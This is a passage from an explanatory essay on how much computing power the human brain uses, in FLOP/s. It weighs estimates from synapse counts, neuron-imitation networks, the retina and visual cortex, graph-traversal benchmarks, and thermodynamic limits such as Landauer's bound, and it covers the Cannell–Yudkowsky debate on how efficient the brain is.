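The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore fell short of a perfect AUC of 1 by about twice as much for human neurons. The area of the dendritic tree accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every simulated cell rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but didn't disappear. A later review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one human and one rat neuron and finds the human one harder to imitate at every network depth.

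This is decent evidence that human neurons are more complex than rat neurons, at least in simulation, but it is not a reason to raise the brain estimate above 10^21. The networks for both species are the same size, so they need the same amount of computing, and we can't tell from the index how much more computing a human neuron needs. The researchers have released the networks on a page called *FCI neuron TCNs*. Each takes up 59 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so it has about 15 million weights. It uses each weight about once per simulated millisecond, which comes to 3×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 3×10^21 for the brain, close to the older figure. With only three layers, the networks reach AUCs above 0.99 for all 24 neurons, including the human ones. They are still far from perfect copies, because a neuron that spikes once a second is silent in 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, and a network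 with a high AUC can still miss spikes.

Something can also be hard to imitate without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Steigman compares a human neuron's abilities to those of a deep network and mentions telling cats from dogs. Beniaguev's group had proposed testing a living neuron's abilities directly by teaching it to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for a high estimate of the brain's computing, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

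Recordings of real activity suggest that neurons behave more simply. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, fitted models in which each input affects a neuron separately, with no special effects from combinations of inputs. These models are equivalent to simple artificial neurons, and they explained most of the variability in activity across several brain regions and species. The two results are compatible because Aizenbud's group drove their simulated cells with random inputs all over the dendrites, which shows what a neuron could do, while Lynn looked at what neurons actually do. Actual behaviour is the better guide for matching a brain's abilities, though the unexplained variability could still matter.

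*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tests whether a larger number of simple units can do as well as fewer complex ones, using artificial networks whose units range from very simple to more complex than cortical neurons. For a fixed total number of parameters, the best network falls between many very simple units and a few very complex ones. As the total grows, the best network has both more units and more complex ones. Some complexity in each unit is therefore useful, but this doesn't mean that every detail of a biological neuron is worth including.

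### Learning, glia and chemical signals

Carlsmith's estimate also has to cover learning, which the brain does while it works. Slow changes add little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, appear or vanish in two weeks. Adjusting the strengths of synapses takes more computation. A rule that changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that trains most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. In a more elaborate theory, each synapse has several hidden variables that keep new memories from wiping out old ones, which might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

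Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, which doesn't change his range. He also rightly counts learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are considerably more channels than synapses, so learning could then require much more computation.

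Other kinds of signal probably add less. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and some process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then change its behaviour. But by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and even if each glial cell took as much computing as a neuron, the total would at most double. Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, drift slowly to whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need around 400 spikes to release a single packet of them.

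Electrical synapses join two cells directly and pass current all the time, so a program simulating them may have to update them at every step. With millisecond steps, each would need 1,000 updates in the time an ordinary synapse receives one spike. Even if only one synapse in 1,000 were electrical, the electrical ones would take as much computing as all the others together. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat them as minor, which is a weaker reason than he has for leaving out the slow chemical signals.

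### Why the count may be too high

Modeling every neuron separately could waste computing. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store once. Wärnberg and Kumar, in a 2017 paper that Carlsmith cites, suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. A program that could track those ten quantities directly might need far less computing than one that tracks every neuron. Carlsmith puts this question at the top of his list for further work. The savings are unclear because the rules governing the ten quantities may be complicated, and the mostly simple tasks that animals perform in laboratories may not use the network's full range.

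Small circuits also suggest that many details don't matter. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce a rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles, and models of this circuit with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautions that its biological details help it change smoothly between modes, and that most models can't reproduce these smooth changes.

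Leaving whole regions of the brain out of the estimate lowers it less than one might hope. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total, and a few people born without one seem to have only mild intellectual problems. But it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and most of its cells have few synapses. It also helps with skilled movement, so an estimate that covers everything a brain can do, including surgery, must count it.

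### What a working copy would cost

Estimates far above 10^17 are often for a different task, copying a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal processes at some chosen level of detail. A simulation, in their terms, only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

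The computing power needed to model a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports rough figures that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. Modelling groups of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, individual spiking neurons 10^18, the chemistry inside the cells 10^25, and the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists, expected the necessary level to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, a range of seven orders of magnitude.

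Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the level of detail an emulation needs as a central unresolved question. Nobody knows whether it has to include glia, neuropeptides, electrical synapses or particular proteins. The researchers propose collecting structural, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly and testing which details a working emulation needs.

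FLOP/s are no longer the main hardware problem for such models either. Research groups have used large GPU clusters to run simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. Zanichelli's team identifies memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. The Rubin chip's shortage of memory compared with the brain also suggests that memory is a bottleneck.

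These estimates are for emulating the brain, and matching its abilities may take less computing. An emulation has to reproduce how the brain reaches each answer, even when there is a simpler way. In locusts, for example, one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, using the physics of its dendrites and cell body. An emulation has to model that physics, while an ordinary program can multiply the numbers directly.

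Estimating a computer's speed from its parts can give a figure that is far too high. A V100 chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who knew nothing about its design might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it does 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real speed. Simulating a chip's parts can also take far more computing than the chip itself does. When enthusiasts simulated every transistor of the old MOS 6502 processor, a computer running at about a billion cycles a second could simulate only about a thousand 6502 cycles a second. Estimates based on synapses and ion channels could be too high for the same reason, if the brain, like a chip, uses many of these parts for each useful operation.

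The opposite error is also possible, because a model that needs little computing can leave out something essential. But the lack of a working model doesn't by itself show that brains need more computing. Giving each of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* a network that needs as much computing as Beniaguev's would take 6×10^12 FLOP/s, about 6% of what one V100 can do. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm with its real wiring and a simulated body could reproduce some of its behaviours, but a shortage of data about how neurons respond and what molecules they contain generally limits such models.

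### How one estimate becomes many

Of the dozens of figures for the brain's computing power, most of those between 10^12 and 10^17 come from the same multiplication, so they are not independent even though they roughly agree. Carlsmith traces this method through estimates by Ralph Merkle in 1989, Robert Freitas in 1996, Bostrom in 1998, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Max Tegmark in 2017, among others.

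| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or operations per second at each | Further step | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | none | 10^16 |
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | divide by 64 bits per word | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom | 5×10^14 | 100 | multiply by 5 bits | 2.5×10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | none | 2×10^16 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | none | 10^15 |

The results differ mainly because their inputs differ. They all use the same method, so if that method is wrong, they are all wrong. Some are in bits and others in calculations or FLOP. Carlsmith considers the rates of 100 and 200 far too high. A rate of 1 would lower Bostrom's figure to 2.5×10^15 and Kurzweil's to 10^14.

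Mistakes can last a long time in this literature. Carver Mead wrote in 1990 that 10^16 synapses each receive about ten pulses a second, and concluded that the brain does 10^16 operations a second, although the product is 10^17. Carlsmith also suspects an inconsistency in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP a second for spiking neurons. The method Sandberg and Bostrom use elsewhere would give 10^19, from 10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps a second. Neuroscientists long repeated that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts showed that the ratio is about one to one.

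Recent papers still use very different figures for the brain's computing. *More than MACs* implies roughly 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16, and Liang uses 10^18. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work for Bio Anchors, so her forecast and his report aren't independent evidence about the brain.

A forecaster can get 10^15, 10^16 or 10^18 FLOP/s from the same facts about the brain, depending on how they count the computation at each synapse. If the brain has 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike a second, counting 1 FLOP per spike gives 10^15 FLOP/s, and counting 10 FLOP per spike gives 10^16. Counting 1 FLOP to update each synapse every millisecond gives 10^18.

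## Checking the estimate against parts of the brain that can be imitated

Anyone who counts neurons and synapses has to guess how much of their activity matters. One way to avoid that guess is to start from a program that already does the job of some part of the brain. If the program uses P operations per second and the part makes up a fraction s of the brain, then

brain estimate = P / s

Carlsmith calls this check the functional method and applies it to the retina and the visual cortex. He trusts its results less than his count of synapses and neurons.

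### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, of which about a million, the ganglion cells, send its output to the brain through the optic nerve. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it well and robot vision programs already did something similar. He assumed that each ganglion cell reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work comes to

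10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled up the same 10^9 by the number of neurons and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons. Scaling by volume also gives different answers depending on the assumed size of the retina. Moravec took it to be less than a centimetre square, while Rahul Sarpeshkar gives it an area of 25 square centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina.

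The figure of 10^9 is incomplete because the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Moravec's total allows each neuron in the brain only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, he accepts that imitating the brain in finer detail would take more computing, "maybe a lot".

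Artificial networks that predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells need far more computation. Carlsmith uses two of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses to natural images, when the cells' own reliability was only 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a different kind of network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith calculates that the salamander network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and the primate network about 10^8. A million cells would therefore need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

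Here are the results for the whole brain, using Carlsmith's scaling factors:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 to 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

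The scaling factor changes the estimate by up to three orders of magnitude, and the choice of program changes it by up to five. The networks' figures also depend on how many cells share each network. The salamander network needs 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but nearly all of that computation is in early layers that other cells can share. Carlsmith assumes that 2,500 cells share one network, which gives 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, but he admits that he has no clear way to choose this number. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. If only ten cells share a network, each needs 2×10^9 FLOP/s, the retina needs 2×10^15 FLOP/s, and the upper end of the brain estimate based on this network rises from 10^19 to 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

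There are good reasons to think these networks use more computing than the retina's job requires. The salamander network uses 2×10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Some programs that name the objects in much larger colour pictures need only half as much computing to process ten pictures a second, and they must do at least some of what the retina does. Nobody has shown that predicting the spikes takes networks this large, and the retina's job may not require reproducing every spike. But the networks also leave out some of what the retina does, since they were trained on a narrow range of images and don't adapt to changes in light. The retina probably needs between 10^9 and 10^14 operations per second, which is too wide a range to check the estimate well.

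Scaling up also assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina. The retina probably learns less than the cortex, has fewer connections and passes signals mostly in one direction, so the cortex might need more computation for its size. But Moravec argued that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

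### The visual cortex

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The right label is among the program's five best guesses about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. The program uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

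The comparison has some basis, because early layers of such programs detect edges at particular angles, much as neurons do in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify pictures to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys, and it explained about half of the variation in that activity that the pictures could account for. Vision is also a fairer test than arithmetic or chess, since the brain evolved to spot food and predators.

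But the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving, and its response to the same picture changes with where the animal thinks it is in a virtual maze. The program doesn't fully match people even at naming objects. Such classifiers can fail on pictures unlike those they trained on, and people can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as particular objects such as their own mug. In one test where people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, networks did better on familiar kinds of picture, but people generally did better when the experimenters altered the pictures.

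Carlsmith therefore adds a factor for how much more computing a program would need to classify pictures fully as well as a person:

brain estimate = 10^10 × shortfall / share of the brain replaced

| Assumptions | Share of visual cortex replaced | Share of brain | Shortfall | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
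| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Some of the shortfall can be explained. A tenfold increase would account for the difference between the program's 150,000 input values and the million fibres of the optic nerve. A hundredfold increase would provide enough computation for BiT-L, a larger program that handles unfamiliar pictures better. Carlsmith says of the last factor of ten, "I basically just pulled this number out of thin air."

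The share of the brain that the program replaces is harder to defend, and it changes the answer at least as much. Carlsmith makes one rough attempt to estimate it from the monkey recordings. In about half of the V1 neurons, the picture explained an average of 28% of the variation in activity, and the networks explained about half of that. Multiplying these gives 7% of V1's activity. If the program replaced 7% of V1 instead of 1%, the high estimate would drop to between 4×10^15 and 4×10^16. But predicting 7% of a region's activity isn't the same as doing 7% of its work. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There may be no correct answer, in which case even a cautious-looking figure such as 1% isn't safe.

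The estimates also depend on which program is chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in one picture, uses 3×10^11 FLOP per picture. Replacing the classifier with it and keeping the other assumptions multiplies every estimate in the table by 300 and raises the middle one to between 3×10^17 and 3×10^18.

### Signals between neurons

Another approach is to measure how fast the brain moves information and ask how much arithmetic computers do when they move information that fast. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second, or TEPS, a measure from a benchmark called Graph500. In this benchmark a computer searches a huge random network of points joined by links, and its score is the number of links, or edges, that it follows each second. AI Impacts treats each synapse as an edge, and each spike that arrives there as one traversal:

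1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on eight supercomputers. The supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each edge they traversed per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio.

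Computers no longer have that ratio either. Fugaku followed 204 trillion edges per second in June 2025, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025), and its arithmetic speed is 4.42×10^17 FLOP/s, according to IT-Online. The American supercomputer Frontier is about three times as fast at arithmetic, at 1.353×10^18 FLOP/s (Tarre, 2026, *HPE takes six of top 10 spots in supercomputer ranking*), but Graph500 lists it at about 30 trillion edges per second.

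| Computers used for the conversion | FLOP/s for each edge per second | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight supercomputers | 500 to 600 | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |
| Fugaku | 2,200 | 4×10^16 to 1.4×10^18 |
| Frontier | 46,000 | 8×10^17 to 3×10^19 |

Switching to Frontier multiplies the brain estimate by about 80, because the ratio depends on how engineers build the machine and how well they program the search. A supercomputer in Wuhan with 252 nodes (the separate computers it is made of) scores almost four times as high on the benchmark as Frontier does with 9,248.

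Paul Christiano compared communication within the brain to communication within a single V100 chip. By his rough figures, the chip does at least as well, so he suggested that the brain's computing might be no greater than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that this argument gets more complicated when the comparison includes memory and energy.

Leaving traversed edges unconverted makes more sense. AI Impacts reads its figure as a minimum for the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and spikes. In 2014 the best computer managed 23 trillion edges per second, near the bottom of the range for the brain. The record on the November 2025 Graph500 list is 410 trillion, well inside that range. NVIDIA reports that this run used 8,192 of its H100 chips to search a network of 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion edges. The network has many more points than the brain has neurons,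 but AI Impacts' count of the brain's synapses is five to nine times the network's number of edges. By this measure, communication is no longer a clear obstacle to a machine on the brain's scale, whatever the right number of FLOP/s is.

### When agreement between methods is evidence

Most of these ranges overlap the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated by counting synapses and neurons. This overlap supports his estimate only if the methods use different information and would probably have given different answers if his estimate were wrong.

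The traversed-edges estimate mostly uses the same information as Carlsmith's. Both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, although AI Impacts calls the traversed-edges estimate "relatively independent" of estimates based on computation. If neurons spike ten times as often as people think, both answers are ten times too low. The only new information is the 500 to 600 FLOP/s per edge, which comes from supercomputers and replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

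Moravec offered a similar check on his own estimate. He supposed that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte. Computers had long been built with about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, so a brain with 10^14 bytes should do about 10^14 instructions per second, which matches his estimate from the retina. The two figures agreed because of how people built computers at the time. The Rubin chip does about 170,000 FLOP/s for every byte of memory, and the same reasoning with that ratio gives the brain 1.7×10^19 FLOP/s.

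The retina and the visual cortex provide more independent evidence, because the amount of computing a vision program uses doesn't depend on counts of synapses or spikes. The forecaster uses neuron and synapse counts only to scale up to the whole brain. The retina is a weak check because estimates based on it run from 10^12 to 10^20, a range so wide that it would have overlapped Carlsmith's count even if that count had been wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The range for the visual cortex is narrower, but only because Carlsmith picked assumptions he calls "very made-up".

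The visual cortex is more useful for testing extreme estimates. If the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, and the part that classifies pictures is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain (the middle assumption), then classifying pictures as well as a person would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. That is at least ten million times what EfficientNet-B2 uses, which is hard to believe because EfficientNet-B2 already labels pictures about as accurately as people do. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same calculation gives 1,000 to 10,000 times what EfficientNet-B2 uses, which is large but not absurd. Carlsmith reasons similarly and takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. Published estimates go as high as 10^28 FLOP/s, so even weak evidence against the highest ones is useful, though it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 10^14 and 10^16.

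Estimates from other tasks are lower. Eric Drexler got 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain from a speech recognition program and 10^13 from a translation program, and Ray Kurzweil got 10^14 from software that locates sounds. But this method works only for tasks that a program can already do on the computers available at the time. If some parts of the brain do work that needs far more computing for their size, nobody could have used them for an estimate, so the results are probably biased low. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the agreement look stronger but doesn't correct this bias.

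## Judging how close the brain is to physical limits

Physics provides another check on the brain estimate that doesn't require a synapse count or a program that does part of the brain's work. Any computer that erases information must give off heat, so the brain's energy supply limits how much information it can erase each second.

The same limit affects how much hardware can improve after machines match the brain, as Jacob Cannell explains in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). If the brain uses a million times as much energy as a practical computer would need, engineers who have matched it can still improve their hardware by about six orders of magnitude. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the 2022 pace, or much less if intelligent machines speed up progress. If the brain is already near the practical limit, matching it will use up most of the possible improvement, and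 Cannell expects machines with human abilities to become feasible only near the end of Moore's law.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can cost

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in two states and can now be in only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible microscopic states of the cell and its surroundings together can't shrink, so the surroundings must end up with at least twice as many as before. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, adding this much entropy takes an amount of heat equal to

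E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, which gives

1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin × 310 kelvin × 0.693 = 3×10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts / 3×10^-21 joules = 7×10^21 bits per second

The brain therefore can't erase more than about 7×10^21 bits a second. The true maximum is somewhat lower, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to processes other than signalling.

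If the brain erased that many bits, each of its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would account for 7 million to 70 million bits per second. The average synapse receives at most about one spike per second, so the brain can be near the Landauer limit only if each spike somehow involves erasing millions of bits.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith uses this figure to look for an upper bound on the brain estimate. An ordinary FLOP erases information because it takes in two numbers and outputs one. With 8-bit numbers, it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running at the brain's temperature and power could do at most 9×10^20 FLOP/s. Standard digital multipliers also erase intermediate results. By one estimate, they erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits at 8-bit precision, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

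These would be firm upper bounds if the brain worked by doing FLOP. Carlsmith explains why they aren't by adding mortar to his bridge comparison. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of it, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge, provided the old one is made of brick. If the old one is made of steel, the weight of its mortar doesn't limit how many bricks the new one needs, because a steel beam may need far less mortar than the bricks that would replace it.

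The brain could be like the steel bridge if it computes reversibly. A computation is reversible if one can work backwards from the output to the input, and such a computation doesn't have to erase anything. For example, multiplication becomes reversible if the computer keeps one of the original numbers. In principle any computation can be done reversibly, and Carlsmith understands the extra time and circuitry to be fairly modest, though some researchers still dispute parts of the theory. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes many FLOP but need not erase any bits, because multiplying the factors gives the original number.

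Carlsmith therefore needs two more claims to get an upper bound. A useful step in the brain must erase at least one bit on average, and one FLOP must be enough to reproduce such a step. The physicists he consulted found both plausible. Jared Kaplan expects most computing systems to erase about one bit per operation. Jess Riedel points out that the brain has to turn trillions of photons into an answer such as which way to dodge a flying rock, which requires discarding a great deal of information.

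The evidence from the brain's machinery is better. A spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports his remark that a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. The smallest unit of energy the brain uses is the roughly 25 kT released by one molecule of ATP, the fuel of its cells. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP. At 20 watts the brain can use at most 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second, so if he is right, fewer than 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it.

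Reversible computing also needs parts that waste almost no energy. The brain probably doesn't have them, because it is warm, its parts are large by molecular standards, and it relies on chemicals drifting across gaps. Engineers have not built reversible computers at scale either. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), the world had spent tens of millions of dollars on reversible computing over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing. Frank, who works on reversible computers, thinks it is reasonable to use the Landauer limit as an upper bound for the brain.

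Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to need more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that even 10^20 is more than enough. He says his best arguments are about how wasteful neurons are and would work almost as well without Landauer's limit. That seems right, so 7×10^21 is a round number in a range he finds implausible rather than a physical limit.

A bound this loose is weak evidence about the likely value. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, Kaplan compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He still finds it a helpful answer to people who think the brain's computing power could be almost anything. The bound is strong evidence against the 10^24 FLOP/s that detailed simulations of neurons' branches might take, and against the highest published estimate of 10^28. The 2×10^21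 FLOP/s implied by deep networks that imitate neurons is under the bound if each FLOP erases one bit and over it if each erases eight. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel expects the true value to be far below the bound, because most of what goes on in brain cells produces entropy without computing anything.

### Half a million times the limit, or close to it

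In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because every stretch of axon and dendrite has to pump thousands of ions in and out before it can carry another spike. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had more than 1.5 billion years to evolve. He takes the brain's inefficiency as one sign that evolution has left a great deal of room for a better design.

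Cannell thinks Yudkowsky has chosen the wrong limit. A working computer has to store bits reliably, do arithmetic with noisy parts and move signals along wires, and each of these takes far more energy than kT ln 2 in any kind of machine people know how to build. After allowing for these energy needs, Cannell estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He thinks a smaller computer with shorter wires could do better by a few orders of magnitude at most.

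Cannell starts with reliability. Heat jostles the parts of a computer, so a bit held in place by very little energy will often flip. The Landauer limit at room temperature is a little under 0.02 electronvolts. At 0.02 electronvolts, a bit has a 49% chance of being wrong, which makes it useless. At 0.1 electronvolts, the chance is 1%. He takes about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy a reliable bit needs.

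*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) answers that a computer that holds a bit with 1 electronvolt can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It has to lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit was. Cannell doesn't deny that such a machine is possible in theory, but replies that conventional chips and brains lose the whole amount every time.

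They also disagree about arithmetic. Cannell thinks a synapse works roughly like a connection in an artificial network, multiplying an incoming signal by a stored strength. The synapse represents these quantities by numbers of charged particles, which fluctuate at random, so a precise result takes many particles. Cannell calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000, which would use between 0.1 and 1 watt across all the brain's synapses. About the same number of ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal.

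DaemonicSigil objects that physics does not require multiplication to use large numbers of particles. He estimates that an ideal digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Cannell calls this nonsense because the estimate leaves out the wiring inside a real multiplier and the extra energy needed to make bits reliable.

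The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. Random fluctuations in the number of particles grow as the square root of that number, so each additional bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. A multiplication at the roughly 5 bits that researchers have measured in synapses would take about 1/64 as many particles as one at 8 bits. Cannell chose 8 partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and partly because the most precise synapses would account for most of the energy. But nobody has shown that the brain needs that much precision to learn.

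Yudkowsky challenged Cannell in the comments on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. One spike at one synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and the cell has to pump all of them back. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit. Cannell answered that a synapse reads a stored strength, multiplies by it and updates it, and that it would naturally look wasteful to anyone who thought it did a single yes-or-no operation. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't explain why a synapse needs 10,000 molecules to do those things.

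Cannell's explanation is that representing a precise quantity takes many particles when each one is noisy. This explains why a synapse built from such particles needs so many of them, but not why a better machine would have to be built that way. *Brain activity and cognition*, a review of the thermodynamics of the brain, lists redundancy and noise among the reasons neural networks operate so far above the physical minimum.

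### What it costs to send a signal

In the most technical part of the argument, Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal uses one bit's worth of energy at every tile. Sending one bit one millimetre would then take between 10 and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which is about what real chips use. The same method gives between 0.1 and 1 watt for the brain's axons and dendrites, within a factor of ten or so of estimates of their actual power use.

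This is wrong as a claim about fundamental physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Steven Byrnes explains why chip wires use so much energy in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier. The energy per bit rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use (500 / 0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as the signal requires.

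Engineers could avoid this waste by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, or by finding a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes thinks several such devices are sound in principle, and some have worked in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. He explains the match between Cannell's figure and real chips by noting that the standard formula for charging a wire to a transistor's voltage gives an answer in the same range. The match therefore doesn't show that chips have reached a physical limit.

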